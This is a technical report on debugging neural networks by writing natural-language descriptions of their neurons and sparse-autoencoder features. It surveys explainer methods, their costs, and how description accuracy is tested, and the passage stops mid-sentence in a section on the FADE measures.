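# Debugging neural networks with natural-language descriptions of their components

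## Component descriptions and the debugging procedure

Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are right on the training examples. Developers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps that lead from an input to an answer, so there is no line of code to look up when the network gets something wrong. Developers can collect more failures, train the network further or put a filter around it, but they may do all of that without learning what went wrong inside.

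Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, work out what each small part of a network responds to and attach a short description in ordinary language, such as "Bible verses" or "words and letters". A person or another AI model can then search the descriptions for parts that look responsible for a failure, much as a programmer searches source code, and change those parts. Unlike source code, which determines what a program does, a description is a guess about what a part does, usually made by another model.

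### Neurons, features and descriptions

The neuron is the smallest component that researchers usually describe. It is a computing unit that outputs one number, its activation, for a given input. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a neuron that detects table lamps in a network that classifies pictures of places. Its activation is high where the picture has a lamp and low elsewhere. In a language model, a neuron produces one activation for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that responds to technical terms from reinforcement learning. Activations can also be negative, and the sign can carry meaning. Another neuron in the same model has strongly positive activations on mentions of the east coast and strongly negative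 ones on text about Puget Sound and Portland. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of these numbers at one layer, which is one of the stages through which a network passes its input.

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large collection of inputs through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, called its exemplars. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) used fifteen images per neuron, with the active regions marked. One neuron's exemplars were patches of grass near animals, and the neuron was inactive for grass with no animal nearby. A description puts the pattern into words, in this case something like "grass near animals".

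Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Hernandez and colleagues found one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents a vast number of concepts by storing each one as a combination of many neurons. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and, like a neuron, has exemplars and a description. For example, an SAE on a medical model might have one feature for lung infections and another for air travel. If the model prescribes antibiotics for a patient with a cough who has just taken a long flight, and only the infection feature is active, that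 is a hint about why it did so. In this report, "component" means either a neuron or a feature.

Two common ways to change a component are ablation and steering. Ablation switches the component off by setting its activation to zero or to its average. For example, one could ablate the table-lamp neuron and see whether the network still recognises bedrooms. Steering raises or lowers a component's activation while the model runs. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature of its model Claude at a high value, and the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

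The fault people most often hope to find this way is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, cows in photographs tend to stand on grass, so a classifier can learn to label a mostly grassy image as a cow. Hernandez and colleagues cite a model trained on both text and images that classified an apple as an iPod because someone had written "iPod" on it.

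### From fixed lists to whole language models

Bau and colleagues produced the first systematic labels by checking every neuron against a list of 1,197 concepts. They assembled images in which most of the objects, parts, materials and colours were already labelled pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they kept the image areas where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then divided the overlap between these areas and a concept's labelled areas by the total area the two covered. A neuron counted as a detector for the concept if the result exceeded a low threshold of 0.04.

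They also tested whether single neurons are worth studying by randomly rotating one layer's activations, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old neurons. The layer could support exactly the same classifications as before, but its units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Meaning is therefore concentrated in individual neurons to some degree, even though the layer could classify just as well without this. The method's main weakness was its list of concepts. A neuron that tracked something outside the list scored badly however clear its meaning was, and unexpected concepts are often what a person looking for faults most wants to find.

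Hernandez and colleagues collected about 60,000 descriptions of exemplars from people and used them to build MILAN, a system that writes a phrase for any neuron in a vision network instead of choosing one from a list. The phrase can express a relation, as in "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". The researchers cautioned that the results are partial and potentially noisy.

Language models followed in May 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. GPT-4 was the explainer, the model that writes the descriptions. OpenAI scored each description from 0 to 1 by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Just over a thousand scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. In October 2024 Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752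 neurons of the Llama model. By the time of Feldhus and Kopf's survey a year later, most such projects on language models dealt with SAE features. Goodfire's 2026 product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises a commercial platform on which companies can "understand and debug" their models. The page is evidence of a market, but the vendor is the only source for the results it reports.

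### The order of work

In one example of the procedure, Hernandez and colleagues planted a fault in an image classifier. They trained it on ten kinds of object, with a thousand pictures of each, and printed the correct name in the corner of half the pictures. They then printed a random name, usually a wrong one, on each test picture. A network that had learned to rely on the printed names would do badly on the test.

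The work starts with descriptions of all the components, or as many as the budget allows. The next job is to test those descriptions on inputs that played no part in writing them, because a wrong one will mislead every later step. Then comes the search for suspects. In the planted case the researchers looked for neurons whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". With a language model, people often start from one particular wrong answer and use attribution, an estimate from gradients of how much each component contributed to that output. (A gradient measures how much the output would shift if the component's activation changed slightly.)

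Once researchers have identified suspect components, they edit the network. Here they ablated the text neurons one at a time, starting with those whose removal least hurt performance on ordinary pictures. The edited network did better on the misleading pictures, though it still relied on text to some extent. A full test of an edit also checks for unintended changes, since a component may have been useful elsewhere in the network's behavior.

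The last step, where possible, is to correct the training data. Ablation doesn't remove the cause of the fault, so a new network trained on the same pictures would most likely learn to read the names printed in the corner again. Removing the names from the pictures removes the reason to learn this. That is trivial when the experimenters added the names themselves. For a language model trained on a large part of the web, finding the documents responsible for a fault is a research problem of its own.

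### The argument for working this way

Testing a model produces a score and a list of wrong answers, but each wrong answer usually has several possible causes. For example, a classifier that misses a cow on a beach may be reacting to the missing grass, the sand or the light. Choi and colleagues argue for tracing behaviour back to the model's internals, which can pinpoint the source of a known fault and also reveal spurious correlations and hidden knowledge.

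Proponents also hope that descriptions will reveal problems nobody thought to test for, because components can be described without anyone first suspecting a problem. The best early example concerns privacy. In one version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, all faces are blurred so that models will not learn from them. Hernandez and colleagues generated descriptions of neurons in twelve networks trained on the blurred pictures, searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose", and inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 142 neurons selective for human faces, compared with 213 in the corresponding networks trained on unblurred pictures. Several seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. Accuracy scores would not have revealed these neurons. However, the researchers chose the keywords, so they already had a suspicion. The example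 is therefore better evidence that descriptions make a suspicion easy to check than that they reveal problems nobody suspected.

Developers usually repair a misbehaving model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning requires a curated dataset, can change behaviour well outside the intended area, and may fix the problem without showing developers what caused it. Transluce's researchers propose first identifying the components behind the behaviour, then intervening on those. In a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presented Monitor, an interface that uses the descriptions of Llama's components to do this for several puzzling behaviours, including the model's incorrect answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

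*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez's January 2026 agenda from the University of Oxford, takes the idea furthest. In its example, a doctor asks a medical model what its advice on surgery was based on and learns that the patient's heart condition and age counted most, but that hair colour counted too. When the doctor says that hair colour should not matter, an agent, meaning a language model that can operate tools, turns the complaint into a hypothesis about the model's components and locates them, so the doctor does not have to look at neurons. The agent then tries several kinds of edit on held-out cases, permanently applies the one that does the least damage, and checks the result.

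No finished system does this yet. Barez offers a plan with proposed experiments, and the claim that no prompt could bring back a behaviour once its components are gone is a prediction. The check in the worked example also looks weak. A second model, the investigator, reads the medical model's activations and answers questions about them. The edit adjusts the medical model until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision, and the check then puts the same question to the same investigator. The edit could therefore change the investigator's answer while the medical model goes on using hair colour. Elsewhere the agenda calls for tests of the medical model's actual recommendations on varied patients, and those tests would have to provide most of the evidence that the edit worked.

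### Three claims that need separate evidence

Accounts of debugging by description tend to conflate three claims: that the description is true of the component, that the component causes the failure, and that editing it repairs the failure without doing too much harm elsewhere. An example from Barez shows the difference. Suppose a neuron activates on "patient age 72" and the explainer calls it an age detector. The neuron might instead respond to risk factors, or to any number above 50. To decide, one feeds the model a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. This test helps show what the neuron responds to, but not whether it influenced the advice against surgery. To test that, one has to ablate the neuron on this patient's record and see if the advice changes. Even if it does, removing the neuron permanently may be a mistake, because age sometimes does bear on whether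 to operate.

A description of what activates a neuron may not explain what the neuron causes, which is a practical problem. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could help the model capitalize the next word or track the number of sentences, and the same description would fit both. OpenAI conceded that even its high-scoring descriptions were "simply describing a correlation". Later in 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions in two ways in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The first test checked whether a neuron activates on all and only the text that its description covers, and the second checked whether it plays the causal role that the description implies. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test and showed little causal effect on the second. As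 of late 2025, Feldhus and Kopf still judged most automated measures of description quality to be correlational.

Choi and colleagues also report that the neurons that contribute most to a given behaviour are sometimes only moderately active when it occurs. Exemplars show a component at its most active, so a description can be accurate about the exemplars but irrelevant to the failure under investigation.

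Barez would conclude that the researchers had found the right components if an edit fixes the problem. That seems too generous. Suppose the neuron labelled "patient age" actually tracks risk factors. Ablating it could still shift the advice towards surgery for the 72-year-old, which would resolve the doctor's complaint and appear to confirm the label. But the edit would harm some other patient, whose risks the model now overlooks. The agenda's own checks could catch this if they are broad enough, and Barez treats each kind of failure as a clue to a different mistake. If the unwanted behaviour persists, the search probably missed some components. Damage to other abilities suggests that the researchers misunderstood what the component does. If the behaviour returns by another route, such as the model using date of birth instead of age, the edit was too narrow.

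## Writing descriptions for every component

A search for "text" or "letter" finds only the components whose descriptions contain those words, so it will miss a neuron that responds to printed labels if the neuron is described as "similar colour patterns". Vague phrases like this are also the easiest to write, because they fit almost any set of exemplars. Researchers therefore want descriptions that are specific but take little effort to produce, since even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

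### Penalising phrases that fit everything

MILAN, the system for vision networks from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, starts from a neuron's exemplar set. In principle this set E contains every image patch x on which the neuron's activation f(x) exceeds a threshold η:

E = {x : f(x) > η}

Nobody can check every possible image, so in practice E holds only the neuron's fifteen exemplars. The researchers set η at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations, which marks the regions of each image where the neuron was unusually active. MILAN then looks for the description d with the highest value of

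log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first probability, p(d | E), is the chance that a person shown these regions would write d. The second, p(d), is the chance that a person would write d about an arbitrary neuron. People write "green areas" about many neurons, so its p(d) is fairly high and subtracting log p(d) adds little to the score. A rare phrase has a large negative log p(d), so subtracting it adds a lot. A description therefore scores well if the exemplars make it much more likely than it usually is.

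The weight λ controls the size of this bonus. Suppose a neuron's exemplars show grass near animals, and three candidates have the following invented probabilities (the scores use natural logarithms):

| Candidate | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green areas | 0.03 | 0.02 | **−3.51** | 0.41 | −2.72 |
| grass near animals | 0.02 | 0.0001 | −3.91 | 5.30 | **−2.07** |
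| grass animal nearness | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | −7.60 | **6.21** | −4.84 |

With λ = 0 the formula is ordinary image captioning, and the generic phrase scores highest because people would write it slightly more often. With λ = 1 the garbled phrase scores highest because hardly anyone writes it. Hernandez and colleagues found that at λ = 1 the formula penalises common words such as "the", and the descriptions stop reading like English. They settled on λ = 0.2, which in the example picks "grass near animals".

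MILAN can't score every possible description, so it builds descriptions word by word, keeping the 50 most probable under p(d | E), and then ranks those 50 by the full formula.

Both probabilities come from trained models: a captioning network for p(d | E) and a small language model for p(d). Existing caption datasets describe single whole images, but MILAN needed phrases describing what several image regions share. The researchers therefore took 20,000 neurons from seven networks (four classifiers, two image generators and a vision transformer) and showed each neuron's exemplar set to three crowd workers, who described what the regions had in common.

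The penalty on common phrases helped slightly. On networks held out of training, it raised similarity to the human descriptions from 0.34 to 0.38 in the best-described network and from 0.30 to 0.31 in the worst. MILAN also made mistakes on unfamiliar material, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it omitted cupcakes from its description of the neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

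### An explainer and a simulator

OpenAI's 2023 method for language models didn't need a collection of human-written descriptions, because GPT-4 could already write descriptions itself. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. OpenAI's researchers ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4, acting as the explainer, read these excerpts along with the activation on each token and wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator, using only the description and a text to predict the neuron's activation on every token. If the description is "months of the year", the simulator should predict a high activation on "March" in "we met in March" and low activations on the other words. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

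Researchers can use scores to improve descriptions as well as grade them. OpenAI asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a description, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description. This raised scores, but the procedure needed a lot of computing power and worked less well on larger models.

Choi and colleagues at Transluce made it cheap enough to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. OpenAI's prompt had listed each token next to its activation, which broke up the text. Transluce instead kept the excerpts whole and marked the highly activating tokens in place. They also generated many descriptions per neuron, varying the exemplars each time, and kept the one with the best score. Scores could differ widely for a single neuron. One neuron's candidates included "tokens with specific capitalized letters", which scored 0.28, and a list of word fragments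 such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86.

Generating many candidate descriptions is practical only if they can be scored quickly, and a large simulator was too slow. The researchers therefore fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly. They also fine-tuned the explainer, OpenAI's small commercial model GPT-4o-mini, on the best of its 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, so that it would write similar descriptions straight away. The original GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 attempts to match what the fine-tuned one achieved in 50.

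The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote the published descriptions, making 25 attempts for each neuron's most positive activations and 25 for its most negative. The explainer cost $15,951 and the simulator's computing time cost $5,174, for a total of about 4.6 cents per neuron. The team's best human annotator took 3.6 minutes per neuron, so one person working at that rate would have needed about 27,500 hours to describe the whole model. The researchers later used descriptions of 8,000 neurons from the database to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer, which scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an explainer of that size without paying for a commercial model.

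Transluce described only the strongest activations, which leaves out the moderate ones that can matter in a failure. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared descriptions based on top exemplars with descriptions based on exemplars from the whole range of activations. Descriptions based on top exemplars were concise and specific but often failed on weaker activations. Sampling the whole range produced descriptions that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful. The wider sample therefore seems the safer default for debugging.

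Paulo and colleagues' open-source tool, Delphi, describes SAE features for about $200 per million. For each feature, it gives an explainer model 40 short excerpts and asks for one description. Checking the descriptions costs far more than writing them. One of the cheaper checks, which asks a model whether each of 100 excerpts fits the description, costs about $5,900 per million features.

### Agents that test their own hypotheses

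An explainer that reads exemplars once cannot test whether its description is wrong. A person would test it by making up a new example and seeing whether the component responds. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 agent that does this for vision networks. MAIA can generate an image from a prompt, edit it (for example, by removing an object), measure the neuron's activation and choose the next test.

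*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar agent for SAE features in language models. The agent starts with four alternative descriptions of a feature, based on ten exemplars. For each description, it writes a text that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or refines the description. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, described one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", but neither activated the feature, because it responds to "can't". Someone investigating how a model handles negation could have wasted a lot of time on the original description.

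In tests on three models, SAGE's descriptions were much better than Neuronpedia's for writing new text that activates the feature, scoring 0.67 against 0.12 in one layer. The gains in predicting activations on existing text were smaller, ranging from zero to 0.18. This difference makes sense because SAGE's agent spends its time writing text to activate the feature, which is also the task in the first test. The tests covered only ten features per layer.

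In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent tests each hypothesis about a feature by writing twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that shouldn't. The first description of one feature mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but after testing, the agent found that the feature responded to informal French.

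They report that a refined description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The French example is better evidence than these percentages, because the original competed against up to four refined versions. With four refined versions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a refined one would come first 80% of the time by chance.

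Parkhamchuk and Payne had a less encouraging result in a late 2025 project for SPAR, a research mentoring programme. They read 50 of Delphi's descriptions and judged that 19 failed, for example because they were too narrow, factually wrong or unreadable. Delphi had described one feature as detecting "short substrings", but the feature responded to tokens ending in "u". Parkhamchuk and Payne then gave an agent tools for testing hypotheses and steering the model. On 27 features, the agent's descriptions averaged 81.6% on automatic scores, compared with 83.8% for Delphi's single pass.

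The transcripts help explain this. In one run the agent tested four theories, then rephrased its description 45 times for a 2% higher score without running another experiment. In others it found the right description halfway through and replaced it with a worse one. The scoring method may also be part of the reason, since Parkhamchuk and Payne found that it favoured simple descriptions over careful ones. The agent did do better on some features where Delphi had failed. For example, one feature responds to nouns about television, but Delphi had described it as responding to the word "on". The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the tools.

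### Several descriptions for one component

A single phrase describing a polysemantic component must either leave something out or be vague enough to cover everything. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each component several descriptions and measures how much they differ. If the descriptions have little in common, the component is probably polysemantic. For example, one component of GPT-2 XL gets separate descriptions for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences or opinions, and for the words "a" and "an" in certain contexts.

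In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o first writes long descriptions that mention every pattern it can see in the exemplars. The system splits these into single conditions, each of the form "This neuron activates when...", and groups conditions with similar meanings. It then picks one description from each group and rewrites it for up to five rounds, each time trying eight versions and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. This rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10.

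Liu and colleagues ended up with about five descriptions per neuron for the neurons they studied in Llama-3.1-8B, and a little over two per neuron in two smaller models. Descriptions of the same neuron can overlap, so these numbers don't count unrelated meanings. One Llama neuron received three descriptions that look like guesses at how broad a single meaning is: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and any town in the world. Grouping the rough descriptions can also lose information. For another neuron, the first rough description was about calculation and the other two were about program code, but all six final descriptions concern code. Liu and colleagues also chose the neurons that activated most often, which may not be typical.

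*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a network can use a coherent concept that has no natural description in human terms. More phrases won't help describe a component that represents such a concept.

### Descriptions from weights and circuits

A language model used as the explainer is itself opaque, and Feldhus and Kopf note that the descriptions can change with the prompt and the choice of explainer. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the explainer and the exemplars with WeightLens. This method works on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

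Each transcoder feature has a reading direction, a vector that determines which activations switch it on, and the model stores every token as a vector too. WeightLens computes

token score = reading direction · token vector

for the whole vocabulary and keeps the tokens whose scores stand far above the rest. It adds tokens inherited from earlier features that feed strongly into this one. Then it runs each candidate through the model on its own and discards any that fail to activate the feature. The surviving tokens are the description.

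WeightLens only works for features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context. It found a valid description for 59% of features in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Where it failed, descriptions based on exemplars were usually poor as well.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applies a similar calculation to SAEs, and also identifies which tokens a feature makes the model more likely to produce. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the list includes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models had a list this coherent, though the share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in early layers mostly matched tokens in the input, and features in late layers matched tokens the model was about to produce. Someone using this method on Llama would therefore need lists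 of both input and output tokens.

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens, which does need exemplars and an explainer. It traces which earlier words in an excerpt contributed to the feature's activation and blanks out the others before the explainer sees the text. One Gemma feature activated on words with no obvious pattern. Removing the irrelevant words made it clear that the feature responded to references to something already mentioned, marked by words such as "this" and "former".

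CircuitLens also groups exemplars by circuit, the set of components that work together to produce the activation. It describes each group separately, then merges the results. NeuronScope groups descriptions by their content, so two wordings of the same pattern can end up in different groups. Grouping by circuit avoids this problem, but it requires a transcoder, and two circuits can still have the same meaning.

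### Choosing a method

Someone debugging a model first has to decide whether to describe neurons or SAE features. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of features scored well above descriptions of neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. Neurons also scored lower in an OpenAI experiment that Atkinson and Feucht recount. The researchers adjusted directions in one layer's activations until GPT-4 could describe them well. The average score for these directions was 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons.

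The main argument for describing neurons is that they are already part of the model. Choi and colleagues found neuron descriptions useful without having to train SAEs. They also suggest that if a model goes wrong because one neuron mixes up two concepts, examining that neuron is a good way to see the fault. An SAE reproduces activations only approximately, so it may miss part of the fault. Large SAEs also contain many features that rarely activate. In one with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, so an explainer would have no examples from which to describe them. If someone has already published an SAE for the model, its features are probably the better place to start. Otherwise, using neurons avoids the compute needed to train one.

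How many descriptions a component needs depends on their use. A single phrase is enough for browsing. Several are better for finding components that might be causing a bug, because a search can then match any of a component's meanings, and a person can quickly discard a false match. Having several matters most before an edit, since ablating a neuron for one of its meanings removes the others too. But it takes considerably more work. For example, with five groups, NeuronScope may score 200 versions for a single neuron.

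Cost largely settles the choice between a single pass and an agent:

| Method | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass (Paulo and colleagues) | $0.0002 per feature | One description, not yet scored |
| Best of 25 (Choi and colleagues) | $0.046 per neuron | Scored descriptions of positive and negative activations |
| Agent (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | $0.39–$1.70 per feature | A description with a record of the tests behind it |
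| Human expert (Choi and colleagues) | 3.6 minutes per neuron | The best of about three drafts |

For a 16,000-feature SAE on one layer, describing every feature in a single pass would cost about $3, while using an agent would cost between $6,000 and $27,000. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent scored no better on average, so running one on every feature is hard to justify. It makes more sense to describe every feature in a single pass and use an agent only on the few that a search turns up. For those, a test such as comparing "won't" with "can't" can show that a feature is unrelated to the failure before anyone edits the model.

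## Testing whether a description is accurate

Explainers usually work from a component's strongest exemplars, and people usually check descriptions against the same exemplars. A description can fit all of them and still be wrong about most of what the component responds to. Suppose a medical model has a component described as "drug doses". In a test collection, the component activates on 1,000 tokens, of which 400 are dose tokens, and the collection contains 2,000 dose tokens in total. The description then covers 40% of the component's activations, and the component activates on only 20% of the dose tokens. But if the strongest activations are all on those 400 tokens, the top 15 exemplars will all show drug doses. Ablating this component to stop the model using doses would change nothing on 1,600 dose tokens and would interfere with 600 tokens that aren't doses.

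### Too broad and too narrow

The 20% in this example is the description's precision, the share of the concept's occurrences that activate the component. The 40% is its recall, the share of the component's activations that the description covers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the difference with six test pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that activates on pets. "Animal" has perfect recall, although only half the animals activate the neuron. "Dog" has perfect precision but misses the cat. Asking people whether the top exemplars match a description measures only recall, so "pet" and "animal" score the same.

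Two common measures combine precision and recall. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The other measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap ratio that Bau and colleagues used for image neurons. The "drug doses" description has an F1 of 0.27 and an IoU of 0.15 (400 shared tokens out of 2,600). That IoU is poor, but it would have exceeded their threshold of 0.04.

To test which measures are trustworthy, Oikarinen and colleagues started with correct labels for a concept. In one test they deleted half the labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In another they added labels at random until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A good measure should fall in both tests. Of 18 measures, only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Plain accuracy failed because most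 components are inactive on most inputs. If the medical test collection had a million tokens, the description "drug doses" would be correct for about 99.8% of them.

OpenAI computed its correlation score on a mixture of top exemplars and random excerpts. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs this way, doubling the number of inputs labeled as matching the description lowered the correlation for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% when they sampled evenly. A few random excerpts rarely include inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, which are needed to show that a description is too broad.

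### The 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the first rigorous audit of machine-written descriptions, found this problem in practice. Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions OpenAI had scored at 0.8 or higher, which put them in the top 0.6%. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence containing each one. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for words that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed the ambiguous ones.

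Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real descriptions did contain information about their neurons, but they missed half of what activated them. The neuron described as "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and also on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron described as "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not to magenta. OpenAI's scores did not predict these errors. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, perhaps partly because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with.

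Huang and colleagues show how an inaccurate description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The description would almost always get a perfect score, although its precision is only 50%.

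Some descriptions were too vague to test without first deciding what they meant. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether a question mark should count. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contained the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better than natural language when decisions depend on a description's exact meaning.

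Their second test was causal. For a neuron described as "years", the tester runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation, then runs the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. The researchers built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together make up 27% of OpenAI's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital.

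Because a model may spread a concept over many neurons, they swapped whole groups, starting with the highest-scoring neurons whose descriptions matched the concept. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons, though descriptions involving numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words did far better than any of these. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect. The descriptions had therefore failed to identify neurons that mattered, although the activation-based method had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so ablating one neuron may not repair a fault.

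### How the dataset changes the meaning

A description also depends on the text in which the researcher looked for exemplars. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT, an older language model from Google, can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. They found the same illusion in combinations of several neurons' activations.

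Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the space in which BERT represents text, and partly to common text datasets, which contain only a narrow range of the sentences English allows. A neuron that responds to a complicated property can therefore appear to respond to whichever simple thing has that property in a particular dataset.

The result for mixtures seems to contradict the rotation test by Bau and colleagues, in which mixtures of neurons matched far fewer concepts than single neurons. The results may differ because Bau and colleagues compared each unit with labelled concepts over a whole dataset, whereas the result for mixtures was based on a handful of top exemplars, which can look coherent by accident.

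A description based on web pages may not accurately describe what the component does on hospital notes, so a description should be tested on several datasets. When someone is debugging a model, one of these should contain text similar to the text on which the model fails.

### What later tests improved

Current protocols deal with several of these weaknesses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top exemplars for each feature, plus five examples from each quarter of the feature's activation range. The test examples come from different articles and include up to 50 where the feature is active, 50 random ones where it is inactive, and up to 50 harder ones where it is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. Random sampling rarely finds these near misses. Two language models, Qwen and Mistral, write descriptions and test each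 other's.

Testers can also write new text from a description, as SAGE's agent does. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of descriptions on Neuronpedia that failed this test. One feature was described as responding to third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another was described as responding to web development instructions, but text written from that description did not activate it because the feature responds to the programming language Dart. This method is good at exposing descriptions that are too broad or wrong, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that it is poor at exposing ones that are too narrow, because the writer produces only what the description mentions. For example, text written for "dog" would never reveal that the neuron also responds to cats.

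Many tests use yes-or-no questions about whether a component is active, which ignore how strongly it activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used 80 artificial features, each with one correct description and one that swapped what activates it strongly with what activates it moderately. Yes-or-no tests ranked the correct description higher for at most 22 of the 80 features, while a test based on rough activation levels did so for 67. The features were designed to make yes-or-no tests fail, so these tests will do better on real features. The weakness still matters in debugging, because the components that cause a failure are sometimes only moderately active.

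Most of these tests also rely on a language model to apply the description. Feldhus and Kopf note that a high score may therefore reflect the model's skill at spotting patterns and owe little to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that this is possible with Neuronpedia's stored tests of GPT-2 features. In these tests a model reads a description and a short excerpt with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit. The site cuts each active excerpt around its strongest activation, which puts that activation on the middle token 91% of the time. In inactive excerpts, the middle token almost never has a mark. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has one, without reading the description, scored 0.979. The language models that read the description scored 0.838. (The score averages accuracy on active and inactive excerpts,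 so guessing gives 0.5.)

Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the site had marked, and the rule's score falls to 0.880 if the marks in inactive excerpts are placed at random. There is also little sign that the models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few excerpts where it gave the wrong answer. But the score alone can't show whether the models used the descriptions. A simple control is to shuffle the descriptions among features and run the test again. On excerpts cut at random points, one commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled.

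### Bad descriptions and bad components

A description may score low because the explainer did a poor job or because the component has no pattern to describe. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to distinguish these cases.

Clarity tests whether text written from the description activates the component more strongly than ordinary text. If p is the chance that a random written text produces a higher activation than a random ordinary one, then

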